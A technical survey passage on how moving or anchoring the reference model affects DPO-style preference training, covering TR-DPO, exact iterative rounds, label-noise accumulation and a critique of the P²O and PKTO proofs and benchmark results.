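Monotonic improvement also compares each policy with the one before it. Suppose the best well-covered policy scores 0.72, the allowance is 0.05 and the current policy scores 0.70. A new policy that scores 0.67 satisfies the bound but is worse than the current one. If developers repeat χPO and use each result as the next reference, the score can fall in every round by up to that round's allowance. With an allowance of 0.02 per round, it can fall by 0.2 over ten rounds without violating the guarantee.

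## Updating the reference model during training

At the first step of DPO, the policy and the reference are the same model. If the preference pairs come from that model, the gradient points toward a higher win rate. Replacing the reference with the current policy makes the two identical again. Several methods do this repeatedly, and an idealised version of them improves expected reward in every round.

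### Trust Region DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, introduced Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO). The method, which dates from 2024, keeps the DPO loss and the fixed dataset but moves $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ during training. It has two versions. The soft update mixes the parameters of the two networks after every gradient step, with a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1:

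$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\omega\,\pi_\theta+(1-\omega)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

The hard update leaves the reference alone for $\tau$ steps and then copies the policy into it:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\pi_\theta$$

Right after a hard update, every implicit reward is zero, so every margin is zero and each pair's weight in the gradient, $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, returns to $\beta/2$. A pair that had reached a margin of 2 had a weight of $0.12\beta$, so the reset makes its weight about four times as large.

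DPO often makes both preferred and rejected responses less likely, and its loss flattens as margins grow. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesise that the flat loss makes this decline hard to reverse, and that resetting the reference restores the loss's slope and curvature. But in their plot at $\beta=0.05$, the average gradient weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, stays above about 0.43 even for ordinary DPO. It starts at 0.5, so it falls by no more than about a seventh, which suggests that there was little to restore on average. Some individual pairs may have lost much more.

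Despite its name, TR-DPO doesn't limit the size of an update. Like DPO, it leaves responses outside the comparisons unconstrained. Resetting the reference model also loosens the limit on total drift. At $\beta=0.05$, a margin of 1 corresponds to a change of 20 nats in the log-odds of two responses. After a reset, the policy can move another 20 nats in the same direction with the same loss as before. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that resetting allows more drift from the supervised fine-tuned model, but argue that this is harmless if quality improves.

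### Results for TR-DPO

A toy experiment supports the hypothesis. A tiny recurrent network generated sequences of three actions and learned from a single comparison. On average over 100 runs, DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the comparison, while both versions of TR-DPO raised the probability of the preferred sequence.

The largest gains on real tasks came from Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. The table gives win rates in percent, as judged by a GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for response length.

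| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Base | Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Instruct | Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 |

The DPO figures come from an earlier paper whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues replicated. The TR-DPO settings, $\omega=0.8$ and $\tau=32$, were the best of those they tried for the base model on AlpacaEval 2, so the result on that benchmark probably overstates the method's performance. With $\omega$ at 0.1 or 0.2, TR-DPO scored slightly below DPO.

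Results for the older Pythia models were mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared TR-DPO with DPO on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, using three model sizes and 500 test prompts per comparison. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in 8 of 12 comparisons. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue, the soft update won on 42.4% of prompts and lost on 32.4%. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it won on 35.0% and lost on 40.6%.

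One of the paper's headline results needs particular caution. With $\tau=512$, the 6.9-billion-parameter model won 49.4% of the summary comparisons and lost 41.0%. The training set had 73,396 pairs, and the listed settings are one pass in batches of 128, or about 573 steps. The reference therefore changed only once, about 60 steps before the end, when the learning rate had fallen below 13% of its peak. TR-DPO and DPO are identical until then. The gap between wins and losses is about two standard errors for 500 prompts, so chance and ordinary variation between training runs could explain much of it.

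The results for the two kinds of update are also hard to reconcile, because how closely the reference follows the policy can't explain both. If the soft update runs after every step, as the paper describes, $\omega=0.6$ leaves the reference only two-thirds of a step behind the policy on average. A hard update every 64 steps leaves it about 32 steps behind. On dialogue, the soft update beat DPO, but the hard update at $\tau=64$ lost 51.0% to 29.6%, and training became unstable for $\tau$ below 16.

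Comparing models at the same KL divergence from the supervised fine-tuned model gives better evidence. TR-DPO's answers to 150 provocative prompts tended to score higher than DPO's in this comparison, particularly at larger divergences. The best-scoring TR-DPO models had also drifted further from the fine-tuned model than the best DPO model had. Total drift alone evidently doesn't determine quality, but this doesn't show that any single update is safe.

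### A guarantee for exact rounds

A proof of improvement is possible if each round solves the KL-regularised problem exactly. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy after $k$ rounds, and let the next round use it as the reference:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\Big)$$

Leaving the policy unchanged is always an option, and it scores $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r]$, because its KL term is zero. The maximum can't be lower than that, so

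$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{k+1}}[r]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

Expected reward therefore rises by at least $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. The argument is the same as in TRPO, except that the surrogate here is exact because the whole response counts as one action. The guarantee holds for every $\beta$, so the steps don't have to be small.

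DPO can in principle carry out these rounds without a reward model. Under the assumptions that make the RLHF optimum the minimum of the DPO loss, DPO with $\pi_k$ as its reference returns $\pi_{k+1}$, even if the responses are not newly sampled.

Suppose three responses start with probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, with $\beta=1$. Each round multiplies their probabilities by $e$, $e^{0.5}$ and 1, then rescales them to sum to 1. In the table, $J$ is the original objective, which penalises drift from the starting policy.

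| Round | Policy | Expected reward | KL from previous round | KL from start | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.200, 0.500, 0.300) | 0.450 | – | 0 | 0.450 |
| 1 | (0.326, 0.494, 0.180) | 0.573 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.512 |
| 2 | (0.471, 0.433, 0.096) | 0.688 | 0.056 | 0.232 | 0.456 |
| 3 | (0.613, 0.342, 0.046) | 0.783 | 0.046 | 0.470 | 0.314 |
| 10 | (0.983, 0.017, <0.001) | 0.992 | 0.002 | 1.509 | −0.518 |

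Expected reward rises in every round, by about twice the guaranteed amount in each of the first three. But $J$ peaks after round 1, because that round solves the original problem. Later rounds raise expected reward without the original penalty's protection against errors in the reward model.

### Small rounds add up to a large change

The drift in the table follows a simple rule. Each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to rescaling, so after $K$ rounds

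$$\pi_K(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,e^{Kr(y)/\beta}$$

If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, $K$ rounds produce the same policy as one round with $\beta$ divided by $K$. For example, ten rounds at $\beta=1$ end at the same policy as one round at $\beta=0.1$. Raising $\beta$ makes the policy change less in each round, but as long as the rounds continue, the policy converges to always giving the response with the highest reward.

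Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, describe training as converging to a different policy, $\pi^\dagger\propto e^{r}$, which they define as optimal. They state that every round of exact iterative DPO reduces the KL divergence from $\pi^\dagger$ to the model by at least $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k)$. Their proof assumes that no policy earns more reward than $\pi^\dagger$, which is false because a policy that always gives the highest-reward response earns more.

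In the example, $\pi^\dagger$ is (0.506, 0.307, 0.186), with an expected reward of 0.660. The model's expected reward exceeds this in round 2. The divergence from $\pi^\dagger$ to the model starts at 0.232 and is 0.084, 0.055 and 0.133 after the first three rounds, so the third round moves the model away from the supposed optimum. The inequality does hold if the optimal policy is the one that always gives the best response.

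The same paper's companion result on SPIN is sound. SPIN treats human-written answers as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected. Its implied reward shrinks as the model comes to resemble the human data, so successive rounds don't keep pushing the model in the same direction. If $\beta\ge1$ and the optimiser finds the exact minimum, each round reduces the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model by at least a fraction $1/\beta$.

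Another way to stop the drift is to keep part of the original reference in every round. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study references of the form $\pi_k^{\,a}\,\pi_0^{\,1-a}$, rescaled to sum to 1. At $a=0$ the reference never changes, and at $a=1$ it is always the last policy. Applied to exact reward-based rounds that start from $\pi_0$, this rule gives

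$$\pi_K(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1-a^K}{1-a}\cdot\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The factor in front of $r/\beta$ rises every round but never exceeds $1/(1-a)$. Expected reward rises with this factor, at a rate proportional to the variance of the reward. With $a=0.5$, the policy in the example improves every round and approaches the one in row 2 of the table, which has an expected reward of 0.688 and a KL divergence of 0.232 from the starting policy. Partial anchoring can therefore raise expected reward every round and limit total drift, if every round is solved exactly.

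TR-DPO's soft update doesn't provide this anchor, although Chen and colleagues cite TR-DPO as the practice that their mixture captures. The update mixes the policy into the previous reference, which is itself a mixture, so the original model's share is multiplied by $1-\omega$ at every step. At $\omega=0.6$, that share is about 0.01% after ten steps.

Chen and colleagues prove their own results for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses the probability of being preferred in place of a Bradley–Terry reward. Suppose the preferences rank the responses consistently, with wider gaps in rank giving preferences at least as strong. If each round uses the last policy as its reference, then after some finite number of rounds the policy becomes less varied in every round, and it converges to always giving the top-ranked response. With partial anchoring some variety remains, but less and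 less as $a$ approaches 1. (If preferences run in a cycle, the rounds can oscillate instead.)

They also simulated these rounds for 4,924 consistent rankings of four responses, built from human ratings. Relying more on the latest policy again drove variety toward zero. The simulations updated probabilities directly instead of training a language model, so they test the formula but not how closely a trained network would match it.

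### What breaks the proof

In practice, training returns some policy $\hat\pi$ that differs from the exact solution $\pi_{k+1}$. The closed form of the KL-regularised objective gives the resulting change in reward exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r]=\beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_k)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1})-\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{k+1})\Big]$$

The last term is the penalty for inexact fitting. Expected reward can't fall if $\hat\pi$ is at least as close to the round's target as the old policy was. In the first round of the example, this allows a fitting error of 0.062 nats, but by the tenth round it allows only 0.003. Doubling $\beta$ cuts the allowed error to roughly a quarter, so smaller steps require a more accurate fit.

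With only one label per pair, the DPO loss never reaches a minimum, so the result of a round depends on when training stops.

Labelling errors can also accumulate. Suppose a judge consistently gives a wrong answer 0.1 more reward than the right one. At $\beta=0.1$, each exact round multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong answer by $e\approx2.7$, so three rounds multiply them by about 20. Errors that vary independently from round to round do less damage because they partly cancel. Over $K$ rounds, their combined effect on the log-odds grows roughly like $\sqrt K$, while the effect of the true reward grows like $K$.

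Stale responses matter when the network can't adjust each response separately. In the politeness example from the previous section, where the data leave out the fawning answer B, one round at $\beta=1$ lowered expected reward from 0.50 to 0.36. Resetting the reference and training again on the same comparison makes the model even more polite and lowers expected reward to 0.18. Another reset and round of training lowers it to 0.08.

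TR-DPO has this weakness because it keeps its original dataset. If developers sampled new pairs from the current policy, B would appear in 30% of the responses at the start. The annotators would reject B whenever it appeared beside the polite answer, and this would happen often enough for the first gradient step to lower the politeness parameter and raise expected reward.

### Do errors accumulate in practice?

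Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, argue that if noisy labels push one round's policy in a wrong direction and that policy becomes the next reference, the next round starts from the mistake and training keeps the new policy close to it. They tested this with three rounds of DPO on a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. After each round, the model generated new responses, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers swapped a fixed share of the labels at random. The table gives the win rate, in percent, against the supervised fine-tuned model.

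| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

Every round improved the win rate when no labels were swapped, but with 10% swapped, the third round lowered it by 1.8 points. That drop is close to the sampling error for 1,000 test prompts, but other measures at the same noise level also worsened. On prompts from a different dataset, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%.

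The reward model's score also fell in the third round, from 0.621 to 0.589. This is the most direct evidence against monotonic improvement in practice, because the same reward model had ranked the training pairs, and all the labels except the swapped ones were meant to raise its score.

The bottom rows are weaker evidence that noise accumulates. Fu and Xue cite the decline with 70% wrong labels as a sign that repeated rounds amplify noise, but an algorithm that learned perfectly from those labels would also get worse each round, because most of them favour the worse response. At 50% the labels carry no information, so any change must come from random error. The win rate there fell by only 1.6 points in two rounds.

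One proposal is to use a weighted average of the parameters of all policies so far as the next reference model, with weights learned from preference data. With 10% of labels swapped, this raised the win rate in every round, to 68.4% in the third. It also helped when no labels were swapped, reaching 70.8% against 63.9%, so its benefit isn't limited to correcting noise. However, the exact guarantee would cover improvement over the averaged model, which may be worse than the latest policy.

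Accumulation can also affect traits that nobody intended to train. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) ran repeated cycles of DPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with data that carried a persona, such as misanthropy. Each cycle used its starting model as the reference. The trait grew stronger when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model, but not when each cycle restarted from the initial model. This fits the formula for $\pi_K$, but the experiment changed the starting point and the reference together, so it can't separate their effects.

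### Convergence on average and the value of fresh data

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes a method that trains in rounds on general preferences, so it doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. The method aims for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In theory it converges to this equilibrium "on-average", which doesn't rule out a bad round because later rounds can make up for it. The paper also reports that "in practice" the method improves monotonically across iterations, but this is an observation from its experiments.

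The paper also bounds how far each round's policy is from that round's exact target. With $N$ samples, the squared total variation is at most of order $1/N$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the three-response example, such a bound would guarantee improvement much more easily in the early rounds than in the late ones. Rewards there lie between 0 and 1, so a total variation error of $d$ lowers expected reward by at most $d$. The first exact round gains 0.123 and the tenth gains 0.005, so the tolerable error is about 23 times smaller in the tenth round and would take roughly 530 times as many samples to reach.

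When training in rounds works better than offline DPO, the moving reference may not be the reason. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared the two approaches using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Three rounds of iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both sizes, even though both started from the same preference data and the iterative version received no extra human labels. A separate preference model, trained on the original data, labelled the new responses.

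Zhang and colleagues identify the separate preference model as a key factor. It was more accurate on newly generated responses than the DPO policy's implicit rewards, even though both models started from the same supervised fine-tuned model. They then trained a policy offline, using the preference model's predicted probabilities as labels for the original pairs. This method needed no repeated generation, performed about as well as iterative DPO, and took about 42% less training time.

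## Clipping probability ratios inside the DPO loss

PPO limits large updates by clipping probability ratios. In *Proximal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add the same clipping to the DPO loss. Their method, P²O, trains on a fixed set of preference pairs without a reward model, and they claim "monotonic preference improvement guarantees" for it. The proofs don't support that claim, and the experiments are too small to show whether P²O beats DPO.

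### How P²O works

P²O takes a batch of pairs, saves the current model as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, makes $K$ gradient steps on that batch, and then moves on to the next batch with a new snapshot. For each preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, it computes the implicit rewards $h_w$ and $h_l$, as DPO does, and the whole-response ratios $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$. It then forms two margins:

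$$m=\rho_w h_w-\rho_l h_l,\qquad m_{\text{clip}}=\mathrm{clip}(\rho_w)\,h_w-\mathrm{clip}(\rho_l)\,h_l$$

The function $\mathrm{clip}$ is the same as in PPO, with the range left out of the notation. The loss also follows PPO in using the smaller of the two terms, and it adds a penalty for drift from the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\min(m,m_{\text{clip}}))\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

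The main experiments use $\epsilon=0.15$, $\beta=0.2$ and $K=3$. Liu and colleagues intend the clipping to limit each update and the KL penalty to limit total drift. P²O never generates responses, so it can measure the KL penalty only on text from the dataset. An optional check stops further updates on a batch when the ratios have moved too far on average, but it doesn't undo the step that moved them.

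### The ratio changes the gradient

In PPO, the ratio multiplies an advantage that stays fixed during the update. In P²O, it multiplies an implicit reward that depends on the policy in training, so the gradient has an extra term:

$$\nabla m=\rho_w(\beta+h_w)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\rho_l(\beta+h_l)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

The gradient of DPO's margin has $\beta$ in place of both $\rho_w(\beta+h_w)$ and $\rho_l(\beta+h_l)$. The two gradients agree at the first step of training, when every $h$ is 0 and every ratio is 1. After that, they differ even at the start of a batch, when the ratios are 1 again. With $\beta=0.2$, a preferred response with $h_w=1$ then gets a weight of 1.2, six times its weight under DPO.

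The weight turns negative when $h$ falls below $-\beta$, which happens once a response has less than $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability. Below that threshold, P²O raises the probability of a rejected response and lowers that of a preferred one. A 64-token response reaches the threshold if each token's probability falls by about 1.6%. DPO often lowers the probabilities of both responses, so this could happen regularly. Liu and colleagues derive the extra factor, $1+h/\beta$, in their appendix and describe it as typically close to 1 near convergence, but their final gradient formula omits it.

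A surrogate for the DPO loss needs the same gradient as that loss at $\pi_{\text{old}}$, but P²O's surrogate has a different one. Suppose $h_w=1$ and $h_l=0$, and an update makes the preferred response 5% more likely and the rejected one 10% more likely. P²O's margin rises from 1 to 1.039, which counts as progress, while DPO's margin falls from 1 to 0.991. The margins also move in opposite directions for smaller steps in the same direction.

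Probability ratios normally correct for data that came from a different policy. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, use them this way. They multiply each pair's entire DPO loss by the ratios of its two responses to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They prove that if the pairs come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the two policies can produce the same responses, the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss on fresh responses from $\pi_\theta$. P²O's ratios multiply the implicit rewards inside the sigmoid, where they make no such correction. (The proof by Nguyen and colleagues concerns the average loss, not improvement. They also truncate the weights in practice to reduce variance, which makes the estimate biased.)

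### Clipping does not stop the gradient

PPO's clipped term has no gradient outside the clipping range, but P²O's still has one because it contains $h_\theta$. If $h_w$ is positive and $\rho_w$ exceeds 1.15, the preferred response contributes $1.15h_w$ to the margin, and $h_w$ keeps rising as the response becomes more likely. The weight on that response is then $1.15\beta$, slightly more than in DPO.

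Liu and colleagues state that such a response contributes no gradient and that this prevents further drift. But their gradient formula multiplies the response's contribution by the clipped ratio, $1+\epsilon$, not by zero. Clipping removes the extra term that the ratio introduced and leaves something close to ordinary DPO.

The clipping range is also very narrow for whole responses. A 64-token response's probability ratio exceeds the upper limit if its tokens' probabilities rise by an average of 0.22%, so a single gradient step could easily overshoot.

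### The KL bound covers only responses in the data

The paper's Proposition 1 says that if $1-\epsilon\le\rho\le1+\epsilon$ for every response in the dataset, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon}+O(\epsilon^3)$$

At $\epsilon=0.15$ the main term is 0.026 nats. The KL divergence is never more than the average of $(\rho-1)^2$ under the old policy, so the conclusion would follow if the condition held for every response the model could give. But the dataset contains only a few responses per prompt.

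Suppose a prompt has four possible responses with probabilities (0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45), and the data compare only the first two. An update to (0.05, 0.05, 0.9, 0) leaves the probability ratios of both compared responses at exactly 1, but the KL divergence is $0.9\log2\approx0.62$ nats. Limiting these ratios constrains a real language model even less, because a pair of long responses accounts for almost none of its distribution.

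The proposition also assumes that the ratios stay in range, but P²O doesn't enforce this. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) showed that even PPO's stronger clipping doesn't enforce it.

### The improvement theorem is false

Let $V(\theta)$ be the average of $\log\sigma(\min(m,m_{\text{clip}}))$, and let $V_0(\theta)$ be the same average with DPO's margin $h_w-h_l$. Theorem 1 says that if the ratios satisfy the condition in Proposition 1, then

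$$V(\theta)\ \ge\ V_0(\theta_{\text{old}})-\frac{\epsilon^2}{8\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h_w-h_l)^2\big]$$

We can test the theorem on one preference pair. Let $\beta=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.15$, and suppose that after an update the implicit rewards are $h_w=1$ and $h_l=0$, with probability ratios of 0.85 and 1. Then $V=\log\sigma(0.85)=-0.356$. Before the update, the preferred response was more likely by a factor of $1/0.85$, so its implicit reward was $1-0.2\log0.85=1.033$ and $V_0=\log\sigma(1.033)=-0.305$. The objective has therefore fallen by 0.051, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.014.

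The appendix derives the theorem from an intermediate bound with $\beta^2$ in place of $\beta$, which gives an upper limit of 0.070 here. This bound also fails when $\epsilon$ is smaller. The table repeats the calculation with the preferred response's ratio at $1-\epsilon$.

| $\epsilon$ | Actual fall | Allowed by the theorem | Allowed by the appendix version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0512 | 0.0141 | 0.0703 |
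| 0.05 | 0.0164 | 0.0016 | 0.0078 |
| 0.01 | 0.0032 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

The fall shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, while both allowances shrink in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. The proof expands $\log\sigma$ around the old margin, which produces a first-order term containing $(\rho_w-1)h_w-(\rho_l-1)h_l$. This term can be negative and of order $\epsilon$. The proof includes the fact that each ratio is within $\epsilon$ of 1, but the final bound omits the term. Training on this pair alone wouldn't produce the update in this example, but training on other pairs that share the same parameters could, and the theorem is stated for every update within the range.

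Even a correct version of Theorem 1 would not guarantee monotonic improvement. Unlike the TRPO bound, it contains no surrogate gain that could outweigh the penalty, so it would allow the objective to fall at every update. The theorem also requires every ratio to be in range, in which case $m$ and $m_{\text{clip}}$ are equal and clipping has no effect.

No repair to the proof could guarantee higher reward either. At the first step, the reference penalty has zero gradient and P²O's gradient is the same as DPO's. P²O therefore also lowers expected reward in the earlier politeness example, however small the step.

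### Convergence and repeated use of a batch

Theorem 2 bounds the average squared gradient of the loss by the sum of a term that shrinks as training continues and $K\epsilon^2G^2$, where $G$ is the largest possible gradient. This bound limits how far training can be from a point where the gradient vanishes, but such a point need not be a good policy. The proof assumes that the difference between P²O's gradient and DPO's goes to zero with $\epsilon$. But the extra terms $h_w$ and $h_l$ are present at the start of every batch, when all ratios are 1, and don't depend on $\epsilon$.

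Liu and colleagues also argue that taking $K$ steps on a batch reduces gradient noise as much as making the batch $K$ times as large. This assumes that the gradients from successive steps are roughly independent, but the steps reuse the same eight pairs and labels, so they repeat any errors in them. The argument gives an optimal $K$ proportional to $1/\epsilon$, or about 6.7 for $\epsilon=0.15$, but in the experiments training collapsed at $K=5$.

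### PKTO adds a moving baseline

The second method, PKTO, borrows from Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which scores each response against a baseline instead of another response. PKTO's baseline $z$ is an average over the preferred responses in the batch. PKTO defines $u_w=h_w-z$ and $u_l=z-h_l$, which should both be positive if the model ranks the pair well. With equal weights, the unclipped margin is $\rho_wu_w-\rho_lu_l$.

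The minus sign appears to be a mistake. When the ratios are 1, this margin is $h_w+h_l-2z$, so the loss would reward the model for making rejected responses more likely. Liu and colleagues say that setting $z=0$ recovers P²O exactly, but with the minus sign the margin becomes $h_w+h_l$ instead of $h_w-h_l$. Their appendix uses $u_w+u_l$, which suggests they meant a plus sign.

With a plus sign, the baseline cancels out of the margin at the start of each batch but not out of the gradient. The weights become $\beta+h_w-z$ and $\beta+h_l-z$. If $z$ follows the average implicit reward of preferred responses, a typical preferred response gets a weight close to $\beta$, as in DPO's margin. The baseline would then undo part of the distortion that the ratio causes, which may be why PKTO drifted less than P²O in the experiments. (The paper defines $z$ both as an average log-ratio per token and as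 an average implicit reward. At $\beta=0.2$, with whole-response rewards, the two agree only for five-token responses.)

PKTO also replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on preferred responses that have become more likely than they were under the reference model. This new penalty doesn't limit the probability of any response outside the data. PKTO's improvement theorem relies on the same argument as P²O's.

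### Accuracy on 100 test pairs

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They used 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs for each of three datasets: HH-RLHF (dialogues), UltraFeedback (varied instructions) and Orca (mainly reasoning). Accuracy is the share of test pairs for which $h_w>h_l$, so random guessing would score 0.5. It doesn't measure the quality of the text the model generates.

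| Model | Dataset | DPO | IPO | KTO | P²O | PKTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | HH-RLHF | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2 | UltraFeedback | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | Orca | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 Medium | HH-RLHF | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2 Medium | UltraFeedback | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Orca | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
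| Llama 3.2 | HH-RLHF | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 | UltraFeedback | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 | Orca | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

P²O came fourth of five on Orca for both larger models, with 0.63 against DPO's 0.77 on one and 0.73 against 0.80 on the other. This contradicts the paper's claim that P²O and PKTO "consistently occupy the top two" places and significantly outperform the other methods.

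With 100 test pairs, an accuracy of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.05. The difference between two methods' accuracies has a standard error of about 0.07 if their errors are independent, and perhaps less because they share test pairs. P²O beats DPO in six of the nine comparisons, but by no more than 0.08. The largest gap is 0.14 in DPO's favour, on Orca with GPT-2 Medium. Averaged over all nine comparisons, accuracy is 0.617 for P²O and 0.610 for DPO.

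PKTO does better, averaging 0.647 and beating DPO in eight of nine comparisons, with one tie. This is the strongest result in the paper, but the three models apparently share the same test pairs, so the comparisons aren't independent. On UltraFeedback, no method scored above 0.52, and with Llama 3.2 all five scored below chance.

### Drift and collapse

A separate table gives GPT-2's accuracy and drift on HH-RLHF at the end of training. Drift is the KL divergence from the reference, in nats per token.

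| Method | Accuracy | KL per token |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.560 | 1.125 |
| IPO | 0.487 | 0.865 |
| KTO | 0.527 | 2.764 |
| P²O | 0.547 | 0.871 |
| PKTO | 0.593 | 0.409 |

Here P²O is less accurate than DPO, although it beat DPO by 0.04 in the main table for the same model and dataset. One run on 100 pairs cannot give an accuracy of 0.547, so these figures must come from a different test set or an average. P²O drifts less than DPO but not less than IPO, which has neither clipping nor a KL penalty.

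P²O's lower drift may also come from its KL penalty, which DPO lacks. In a test of P²O alone, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 cut the drift from about 1.0 to 0.3 and barely changed accuracy. A fair comparison would give DPO the same penalty and the same three steps per batch.

Removing parts of P²O had the following effects, again for GPT-2 on HH-RLHF:

| Version of P²O | Accuracy | KL |
|---|---|---|
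| Full method, three steps per batch | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| No KL penalty | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| No clipping | 0.48 | 60.9 |
| Full method, five steps per batch | collapsed | over 60 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the third row that clipping is the essential stabiliser. But unlike DPO, P²O without clipping multiplies each implicit reward in its margin by an unbounded ratio. Making a preferred response ten times as likely therefore raises its reward and also multiplies that reward by ten. Ordinary DPO's KL was only about 1.1, although it apparently made fewer steps per batch. Clipping may therefore be necessary mainly to control an instability that the ratio introduced.

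The collapse at five steps is direct evidence that clipping doesn't limit the policy. With 400 training pairs, batches of eight and two passes through the data, training takes 100 snapshots. If every response's ratio stayed below 1.15 each time, no response could become more than $1.15^{100}$, or about 1.2 million, times as likely as under the reference. The KL divergence from the reference would then be at most 14 nats for a whole response, but it exceeded 60 with clipping switched on.

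Reward-based training with clipped ratios can also collapse when it reuses a batch too often. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, found that GRPO became unstable at about eight iterations per batch and collapsed by sixteen in most configurations. They replaced the clipped term with

$$\rho A-\frac{|A|}{2\epsilon}(\rho-1)^2$$

This expression peaks at a ratio of $1+\epsilon$ for good actions and $1-\epsilon$ for bad ones. If the ratio goes further, the gradient pulls it back, which kept training stable for more iterations. P²O's clipped term does not pull the ratio back.

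### Earlier proximal preference losses

The similarly named P3O, from Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, has a firmer theoretical basis. It samples two responses from the current model for each prompt and scores them with a reward model. Wu and colleagues prove that for any policy $\pi_\theta$ whose responses $\pi_{\text{old}}$ can also produce, the gradient of expected reward is

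$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[(r_1-r_2)\,\rho_1\rho_2\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}\Big]$$

A small enough step along this gradient raises the reward model's average score if the gradient is exact and nonzero. Wu and colleagues describe P3O as offering "guaranteed policy improvement", but they give no theorem for steps of a definite size or for gradients estimated from samples. Their other theorem shows that adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt leaves the update unchanged, which isn't true of PPO.

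One version of P3O clips the log-odds of the two responses and treats the reward difference and the ratios as constants. The gradient for a pair therefore vanishes once its log-odds have moved far enough in the favoured direction. Both responses can still become less likely together, since that leaves their log-odds unchanged. In the ablation, clipping gave more reward for the same KL divergence, especially early in training and at high learning rates, but slightly reduced the final reward. With GPT-4 as the judge, this version won 57.0% of its comparisons with PPO.

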